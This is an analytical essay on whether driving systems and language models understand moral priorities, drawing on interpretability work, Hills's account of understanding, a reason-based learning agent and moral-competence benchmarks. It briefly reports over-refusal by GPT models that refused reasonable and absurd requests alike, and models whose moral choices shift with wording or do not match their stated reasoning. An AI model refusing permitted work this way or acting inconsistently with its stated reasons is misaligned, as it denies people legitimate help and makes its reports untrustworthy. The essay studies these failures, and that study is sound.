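The evidence is strongest for the conceptual level. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studying the language model Claude 3 Sonnet found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was active for pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was the subject. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

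That last step is important because almost any system that predicts well will contain something that correlates with what it predicts. Beckmann and Queloz cite philosophers who think that a feature represents a thing only if the system uses that feature to produce its successful behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5 shows why this matters for cars. Its planned paths often ran into simulated obstacles even though researchers could detect those obstacles in its internal state.

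Some of the evidence for principled understanding comes from grokking, in which a network may seem to memorise its training examples for a long time and then suddenly start to do well on cases it was not trained on. Its internal workings usually become simpler at about the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule. Blockhead could not do this, because its table of answers contains no rule.

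Higher levels of understanding do not replace lower ones, however. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same language model can use a general principle for one task and a crude shortcut for another. A driving model might slow beside a parked van because it represents the possibility of a hidden child, but slow beside a school because drivers in its training data usually did. It would then be more useful to ask which mechanism produced a particular decision than whether the model as a whole understands.

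These findings concern large language models, whereas a hand-written cost function has no learned features to discover. They also concern whether a model grasps facts and principles. A network could represent children accurately and still plan a path that hits one if nothing in its training or planner counted the child's injury as a cost. In a car that combines a language model with a conventional planner, the understanding of children and the priority given to their safety could be in different programs.

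Lu (2026) says in *Meta-ethics and AI* that a car's tendency to avoid people is no evidence that it intends to do right, because preprogrammed rules explain it. Lu compares rule-following machines to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive search and human-designed formulas. Observers didn't credit Deep Blue with insight, but they did credit AlphaGo, which found strategies in the game of Go that professional players began to study. Lu suggests that if an AI derived moral principles of its own, intended to follow them and revised them when they conflicted, we might likewise have to say that it had its own ethics, but thinks no current AI does this.

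Lu's remark is out of date for cars whose driving networks learned from recordings, because preprogrammed rules don't explain their behaviour. But the comparison with AlphaGo is also limited, because AlphaGo found new ways to win but did not choose winning as its goal. A driving network might likewise find a better way to pass a row of parked cars, but its aim of not hitting anyone would still come entirely from its training.

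### When it helps to say that the car "wants" something

A pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of a self-driving car can't inspect its software. But if she assumes that the car has noticed her and doesn't want to hit her, she will usually predict correctly that it will stop. She is taking the intentional stance, an idea Moor borrowed from Dennett. Dennett contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

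The intentional stance works for the car because its planner chooses actions that keep the pedestrian's risk low, given what its sensors have detected. It works less well when something goes wrong. A driver who wanted to avoid Elaine Herzberg would have braked as soon as he knew that she was in his way, but Uber's software delayed braking for a second. A driver who knew why a school bus had stopped wouldn't have started moving to get out of its way. To explain either event, investigators had to take the design stance and find the relevant instruction.

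Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is little more than being a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as if it had them. If he is right, the usefulness of treating a system this way nearly settles whether it has beliefs and desires. The usual counterexample is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that only looks up its replies in a table, even though we could predict them by treating it as an intelligent speaker. Dennett's defenders can answer that the table would be too large for anyone to build, and that any real machine with the same abilities would need some internal organisation.

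Even by Dennett's standard, a self-driving car has only a limited desire to keep children safe. A person with that desire drives carefully near schools, but she also worries after a near miss, supports a lower speed limit and calls for help when someone is hurt. In the Santa Monica case, a human agent in Michigan called 911. The desire we attribute to the car predicts almost nothing beyond its speed and steering in ordinary traffic.

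### Trust and responsibility

Talk of what a car wants or cares about also affects the people who hear it. In an experiment published in 2014, the psychologists Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and others rode in one that controlled its own steering and speed. For a third group, the self-driving car also had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted Iris more than the self-driving car without a name or voice, although it drove no better. They also blamed Iris less after a simulated accident that another driver caused.

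This was a small study of people inside a simulated car, so it doesn't show how pedestrians would react to a real car on the street. But the extra trust had nothing to do with safety, and a company could produce the same effect by advertising that its cars care about children. A parent who believed the advertising might let a child cross in front of a car without checking whether it was slowing down.

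Véliz worries most that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, they may stop blaming those who designed, tested and deployed them, which would encourage recklessness. She quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls such terms "linguistic Trojan horses" because they bring in human ideas that don't apply to the machine. Rinesi argues more bluntly in an opinion piece that when a company rushes a poorly tested car to market and it hits a pedestrian, talk of ethical robots makes an engineering failure look like a moral lapse by the machine.

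The word "reasoned" in Waymo's recall report slightly obscures the company's responsibility. If the company had written that it released faulty software in August 2025, readers would know who made the mistake and when. HKUST's phrase "moral reasoning" similarly gives a planner credit for its designers' choices.

Véliz says that punishing a robot would be only for show, because it values nothing that anyone could take away. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that military robots will make mistakes, and that useful ones would have to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them. A car could do this to some extent, for example by treating a pedestrian's angry gesture as evidence that it had passed too close. This feedback would be useful, but it would not compensate anyone the car had injured or give its manufacturer a reason to test the next version more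 carefully.

Calling a machine a moral agent doesn't have to excuse its maker. A bus driver is a full moral agent, and her employer can still be liable if she runs someone over. So even if a future car did understand why children matter, a court could hold the company responsible for what the car did. Denying that cars understand anything doesn't make it easy to decide who is to blame, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that traditional accounts of responsibility describe people whose actions have clear, direct consequences, and that technology complicates this picture. But people still chose a trained network's data, decided which tests were enough, and approved the car for the road, even if none of them chose the network's priorities.

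## Testing whether a system that ranks victims understands anything

A clerk at a hospital's emergency desk uses a table to decide who sees a doctor first. Crushing chest pain is at the top, then a broken wrist, then an itchy rash. The clerk applies the table without mistakes, but nobody has told him the reason for the order, and he assumes it ranks patients by how much pain they are in. A man comes in with his lips swelling after a wasp sting. The table doesn't mention swollen lips and the man isn't in pain, so the clerk puts him with the rashes. A nurse would send him straight through, because she knows that the order depends on how soon a patient could die or suffer lasting harm without treatment, and that the man's throat may soon close.

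Until the man arrived, the clerk and the nurse would have put every patient in the same order, so nobody watching them handle the usual complaints could have told that only the nurse understood the table. A car that ranks the people it might hit raises the same problem. Testers can learn its ranking from its usual choices, but they need unusual cases to find out whether anything in the software corresponds to the reason for that ranking.

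### Moral understanding as a set of abilities

In 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills proposed that understanding why a moral claim is true means having certain abilities. Take the claim that a car should be especially careful around people on foot. The reason might be that a collision would injure them badly and that they may not be able to get out of the way. On Hills's account, someone who understands the claim can:

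1. follow another person's explanation of it
2. explain it in her own words
3. draw the conclusion from the reason
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, from a similar reason
5. give the reason when she hears only the conclusion
6. give the right reason in a similar case

This requires more than knowing the reason. If the nurse tells the clerk that the order depends on how soon a patient could come to harm, he knows why chest pain comes first, because he heard it from someone reliable. On Hills's account, he doesn't understand why it comes first until he can work out for himself where the wasp sting belongs.

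The abilities come in degrees, so a person or a machine could understand a priority a little. The claim also has to be true for anyone to understand why it is true. Respondents to the Moral Machine survey preferred to save athletes over overweight people. If an athlete's life doesn't matter more, no person can understand why it does, and neither can a model that has learned the preference, however well the model defends it.

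The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that this conception is too narrow. She thinks moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. A driver who once had to jump out of the way of a car may understand pedestrians much better afterwards, even if she explains the duty to slow down in the same words as before. Hills could reply that the driver's abilities have improved, because she now notices dangers to pedestrians that she used to miss. A test with new cases would detect that improvement. But if the experience matters in itself, a machine that has never been in danger lacks something that such a test can't measure.

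*Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* objects that accounts like Hills's don't explain why people with moral understanding can stop relying on others to tell them what to do. Hills's list also gives a lot of weight to talking. A school crossing guard may see at a glance which child is about to run, and hold up the traffic for him, but be unable to say how she knew or why it mattered. We would still say she understands something about protecting children. This matters when comparing machines, because a language model can produce an explanation of almost anything, while a cost function can't explain anything. A system's behavior in new cases is therefore better evidence of understanding than how well it talks.

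### Four designs and four new cases

Suppose a car meets each of these people or objects in the road:

- a cyclist who has fallen and is lying in the lane
- an adult crossing in a wheelchair
- a child-sized mannequin from a clothes shop
- a pedestrian who has run into the road to escape an attacker

The reason for taking care applies even more strongly to the cyclist, who can't jump aside, and often to the wheelchair user. It doesn't apply to the mannequin, although a car should brake for anything that might be a child until it has good evidence otherwise. The fleeing pedestrian is as fragile as anyone else and has a good reason to be in the road.

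Nobody has tested all four designs on these cases. In the table, "M" marks a verdict based on measurements, and the other verdicts are inferences from how each design works. The traffic rule is to give way to pedestrians on a crosswalk.

| Ability | Weighted cost function | Fixed traffic rule | Model trained on survey choices | Language-model driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | No | No | No | Weakly (M) |
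| Explain the priority | No | No | No | Yes, but the driving may not match (M) |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Partly | No | No | Depends on the model (M) |
| New case: fallen cyclist | Partly | No | No | Probably, in words |
| New case: wheelchair user | Partly | Yes, if the rule covers her | No | Depends on the model (M) |
| New case: mannequin | No | No | No | Probably, in words |
| New case: fleeing pedestrian | No | No | No | Probably, in words |
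| Give the reason, in old and new cases | No | No | No | Probably, in words |

The cost function does better than the traffic rule at drawing a conclusion from the reason. The harm formula in Geisslinger and colleagues' Munich planner makes the car more cautious because of facts that make pedestrians vulnerable, although engineers chose which facts it uses.

This helps the fallen cyclist if the detector still recognises her as a person, but the formula cannot represent the danger of her going under the wheels. The wheelchair user gets the same harm value as other unprotected people. Her difficulty in moving aside matters only if the forecast of her path reflects it.

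If the detector labels a mannequin as a pedestrian, the planner protects it as it would protect a child. Suppose braking in the lane leaves a risk of 0.3 to the mannequin, while swerving removes that risk but creates a risk of 0.2 to an adult. A planner that chooses the lower total risk swerves towards the adult.

The fleeing pedestrian is worse off because the planner gives less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules. Geisslinger and colleagues want the reduction to depend on the kind and severity of the violation, but fleeing an attacker changes neither. Engineers could add an exception for people fleeing danger, but they would also have to anticipate other good reasons for breaking the rules.

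The crosswalk rule handles the wheelchair user correctly if its definition of a pedestrian includes her. It doesn't require the car to do anything for the cyclist in the lane or for someone who runs into the road away from the crosswalk, and it makes the car wait for a mannequin on the crosswalk until somebody removes it. A real car would also have general collision avoidance, so these results apply only to the rule.

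The survey model cannot represent most of the cases. None of the Moral Machine's characters rides a bicycle or uses a wheelchair, so engineers would have to enter the cyclist and the wheelchair user as ordinary men or women. They would have to enter the mannequin as a child or leave it out. The model would give the fleeing pedestrian the usual penalty for crossing illegally.

Of the four, only a language-model driver could attempt everything on Hills's list. The results so far are mixed, and some come from general-purpose models that answered questions without driving. In the FairYield benchmark, LLaVA-NeXT hardly ever chose to stop, even after answering that someone could not cross safely unless it stopped. This is almost purely a failure to draw the conclusion from the reason. Llama-3.1 nearly always chose to stop, including for disabled people, but Qwen-3 seldom did for people described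 as paralysed.

A good language model could probably give a sensible account of the mannequin and the attacker. But nobody has shown that the car would brake according to that account, since in the models that do drive, text has influenced the planned path only weakly or unreliably.

### A learning agent with explicit reasons

None of these designs keeps a list of moral reasons that people can inspect and correct. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University (Dargasz, 2025), describes an agent that does. The agent learns its practical skills through reinforcement learning, in which software learns from reward signals, but it stores its moral reasons separately.

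The agent moves around a simulated grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. It has to deliver a package to the far shore. People also cross the bridge, and the agent may push them into the water if it collides with them. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out.

Each reason takes the form of a "default rule", which links a fact to an obligation and holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The agent can learn two of them:

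- If a person is on the bridge, do not push anyone off.
- If a person is in the water, rescue them.

At every step, the agent reads the true facts from the simulator, finds the rules that apply, and checks whether any single action satisfies all of them. If none does, it follows the rule with the higher priority, or picks a rule at random if it has no priority order for them.

What the agent does next depends on the kind of obligation. Not pushing people is a constraint, so a filter blocks the dangerous move and the agent continues its delivery. Rescue is a goal, so the agent pauses the delivery, and a network that Dargasz trained for rescues chooses its movements.

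The agent starts with no rules. When it neglects a duty, a "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, corrects it by naming the duty and the fact that gives rise to it. The agent adds the rule linking the two if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it has just followed.

Suppose the agent has both rules, one against pushing people and one for rescuing a person in the water, but has not ranked them. It is beside someone on the bridge, and it can only reach a drowning person in time by moving down, into the person beside it. No action satisfies both rules, so it picks one of the rules at random. If it picks the rule against pushing, the filter blocks the move down, and the agent steps left to continue its delivery. The judge replies with "rescue" and "person in the water". The agent already has that rule, so it only moves it above the rule against pushing, and the next time the two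 conflict in the same situation, it goes to the rescue.

In the experiments, the judge was a program that always put the duty to rescue above the duty not to push. The simulation didn't show the agent how long a person in the water had left. Dargasz reports that the agent learned sound reasoning from the judge's corrections and acted in line with the obligations it derived, although the tests also exposed limitations.

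One weakness is that the order of the rules is fixed, so the agent always ranks rescue first. Dargasz points out that people's intuitions about this dilemma depend on how likely the agent is to push the person off, how much harm that would do, and whether a rescue would still be possible after waiting. John Horty, the philosopher whose logic Dargasz uses, also described a version in which reasons can change the order, which would suit the dilemma better.

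The agent does better than the cost function by Hills's standard. It can take in an explanation, but only if it consists of one duty and one fact, and it draws the conclusion from the reason. It can also display the rule behind an action. The displayed rule is more trustworthy than a language-model driver's sentence, because the rule controls what the agent does.

The agent does much worse in similar cases. If someone were trapped under a fallen tree, it would continue with its delivery because it has no rule about trees. Dargasz allows engineers to add general knowledge, such as the fact that a drowning person is a person in need. The agent would go to the tree if it had a rule about helping people in need and were also told that trapped people are in need. But the engineers, not the agent, would have connected drowning with being trapped, and Hills's test is for the ability to make that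 connection.

The stored reasons are also incomplete. The agent can report that it went to the river because a person was in the water, but not why people in water need rescuing. The clerk can likewise say that a patient went first because of chest pain, but not why chest pain is urgent. The agent resembles a clerk whose table other people can correct one line at a time.

### Evaluating competence instead of correct answers

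The problem with the clerk also affects tests of language models. A 2026 paper in Nature, described by the university news service UAB Reporter (2026), distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Language models have in effect memorised the published test questions and what experts wrote about them, so a high score may show only performance.

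In the Nature paper, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities propose new questions that a model cannot have seen, including one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own child's half-brother. They also propose changing each question in ways that matter and ways that don't. Deceiving a spouse is usually more acceptable when planning a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. For a car, the colour of a child's coat shouldn't matter if the child is equally visible, but a high fence between the child and the road should. Joshua May, one of the authors, doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

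*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a stricter definition of competence that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models would not meet it. Changing the test questions would not help much in deciding whether a future system did, because a system can respond to concerns without having them.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid deciding which answers are right. They look for four properties in a model's choices, which this table illustrates with invented driving examples:

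| Property | Requirement | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Irrelevant changes make no difference | It slows equally for a child in red and a child in blue |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, choices move in one direction | It never speeds up as a child gets closer to the road |
| Decisiveness | The same situation nearly always gets the same choice | It does not yield at random half the time |
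| Pareto viability | It avoids any option that is worse for everyone than another permitted one | It does not squeeze past a cyclist when an empty lane would suit them both better |

The researchers tested nine models in three written scenarios. In one, an agent that monitors a factory detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but waiting will probably do harm. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, with the leak ranging from a contained breach to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They also wrote versions in which everyone involved agreed on what to do. They ran 10,500 trials on each model.

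No model showed all four properties across the three scenarios. Changing the wording alone could shift how often a model took an action by as much as 99 percentage points. A model whose choices depend that much on wording has no settled priority to understand.

Passing a test of these four properties would show much less about a system than failing it does. A hand-written cost function gives the same result for the same numbers every time, so it would do well on stability and decisiveness without understanding anything. It might do worse than a simple rule on the last property, because the equality term in the Munich planner can favour a path that raises a pedestrian's risk and helps nobody. Libert and colleagues fairly describe the four properties as a floor for alignment.

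Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, is more optimistic about language models. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and he thinks the best models are already close to some parts of it. An earlier study, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025), found that several models were much worse than people at picking out morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail. Lazar, who worked on that study, says it used only 12 cases. In a later test with 1,000 cases, extra detail hardly affected which facts the models picked out.

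*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which Lazar also worked on, asked models to write marking schemes for moral analyses. The models' schemes covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is impressive evidence of one of Hills's abilities, giving reasons, but weaker evidence of the ability to apply them. Lazar also distinguishes knowing which actions the reasons support from being disposed to take those actions.

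His group's results on coherence are less encouraging. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, with each rung more worth choosing than the one below, and had models compare every rung with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose higher rungs at least as often as lower ones. The best models scored between 70% and 80%. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not test moral reasoning adequately.

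So models may analyse a written case well and still choose inconsistently, and for a car the choices matter more. Written cases also make the analysis easier, because whoever describes a street in a paragraph has already selected most of what is important. Lazar's group has labelled 190 first-person video clips to test models on less selective material, but has no human scores for comparison. A driving model that does well on written descriptions of the fallen cyclist should still be tested on whether it finds her on video and stops.

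### Whether ranking shows at least minimal understanding

One might think that a system must understand something if it can rank children, adults and traffic cones sensibly, because the ranking isn't random and understanding comes in degrees.

But a ranking can be consistent and have nothing to do with morality. A program that ranked road users alphabetically would consistently put adults above children, and children above wheelchair users. Wasson and colleagues make the same point about language models. A model whose choices fit no ranking cannot have been weighing the values according to one, but if its choices do fit a ranking, a process with no moral content might still have produced them.

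Even when a system explains its choices well, we can still doubt whether it understands anything. Wasson and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between military targets. It judges that distressing civilians is worse than damaging an ally's tanks, that damaging the tanks is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than distressing civilians. It could defend each judgement well, but no single ranking of the three harms could have led to all of these judgements.

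In the researchers' own tests, few models had a firm ranking. They required at least 90% of a model's choice probability to agree with a single order for every pair. Only 8 of the 60 sets of choices passed, and six of those were from GPT-5.2. In one set, swapping the order of the options moved physical harm from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking of seven violations. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent, based on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. People show similar order effects, so inconsistency alone doesn't rule out understanding.

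Better evidence would be a ranking that changes when the reasons for protecting someone change. For example, the system would give a cyclist more room after she falls, and would stop protecting the mannequin at a real person's expense once it had identified it as a mannequin. The Munich planner has a little of this sensitivity, because its harm value depends on speed and mass. It seems more accurate to say that the planner responds to some of the facts behind the priority, since calling this even minimal understanding would mean that a spreadsheet with the same formula understands too. The word "understanding" seems better kept for systems that can extend the reason to cases their designers left out.

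### Whether a system that understood would refuse to rank

The opposite argument is that ranking victims is evidence against understanding. On this view, a person who understands that all lives have equal worth will refuse to say whether a child or an adult should die, and a machine that answers every such question lacks that understanding. German law requires the same refusal of driverless cars when age is the only difference between the victims.

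But refusing is easy to program. A filter that rejects any question mentioning age would refuse to rank a child against an adult, but also to say whether a seven-year-old is likely to run into the road. Lazar describes a study of people who wanted help getting around rules, in which OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether the rule was reasonable or absurd. The study wasn't about victims, but it shows that frequent refusal can come from a failure to distinguish between cases.

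A car also cannot opt out like a person answering a survey, because whatever its software does in an emergency, including nothing, has a result. Libert and colleagues therefore count a model as decisive if it consistently chooses inaction. The software can still ignore certain facts. It could brake in its lane no matter who is ahead, or choose between equal risks at random.

Understanding does not always lead people to refuse to rank victims. Some people think a child should come first because she has more of her life ahead of her. They may be wrong, but they can apply this reason to new cases and follow objections to it. If they are right, they could meet Hills's standard while ranking the child above the adult.

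A nurse at an emergency desk puts a patient with a wasp sting ahead of one with a broken wrist because he needs help sooner, but she would refuse to put a lawyer ahead of a cleaner. Her refusal is evidence of understanding because it is selective and follows from the same reason as her ranking.

An engineer could test a car for this selectivity by showing it pairs of figures in simulation. The car should show no preference by age between a child and an adult at equal risk. It should protect a child over a mannequin once its sensors have clearly identified both. It should leave more room for a cyclist who has fallen than for one who is riding away. A car forbidden to compare human shapes at all would fail the mannequin test, and a car that used a fixed ranking by category would fail the cyclist test.
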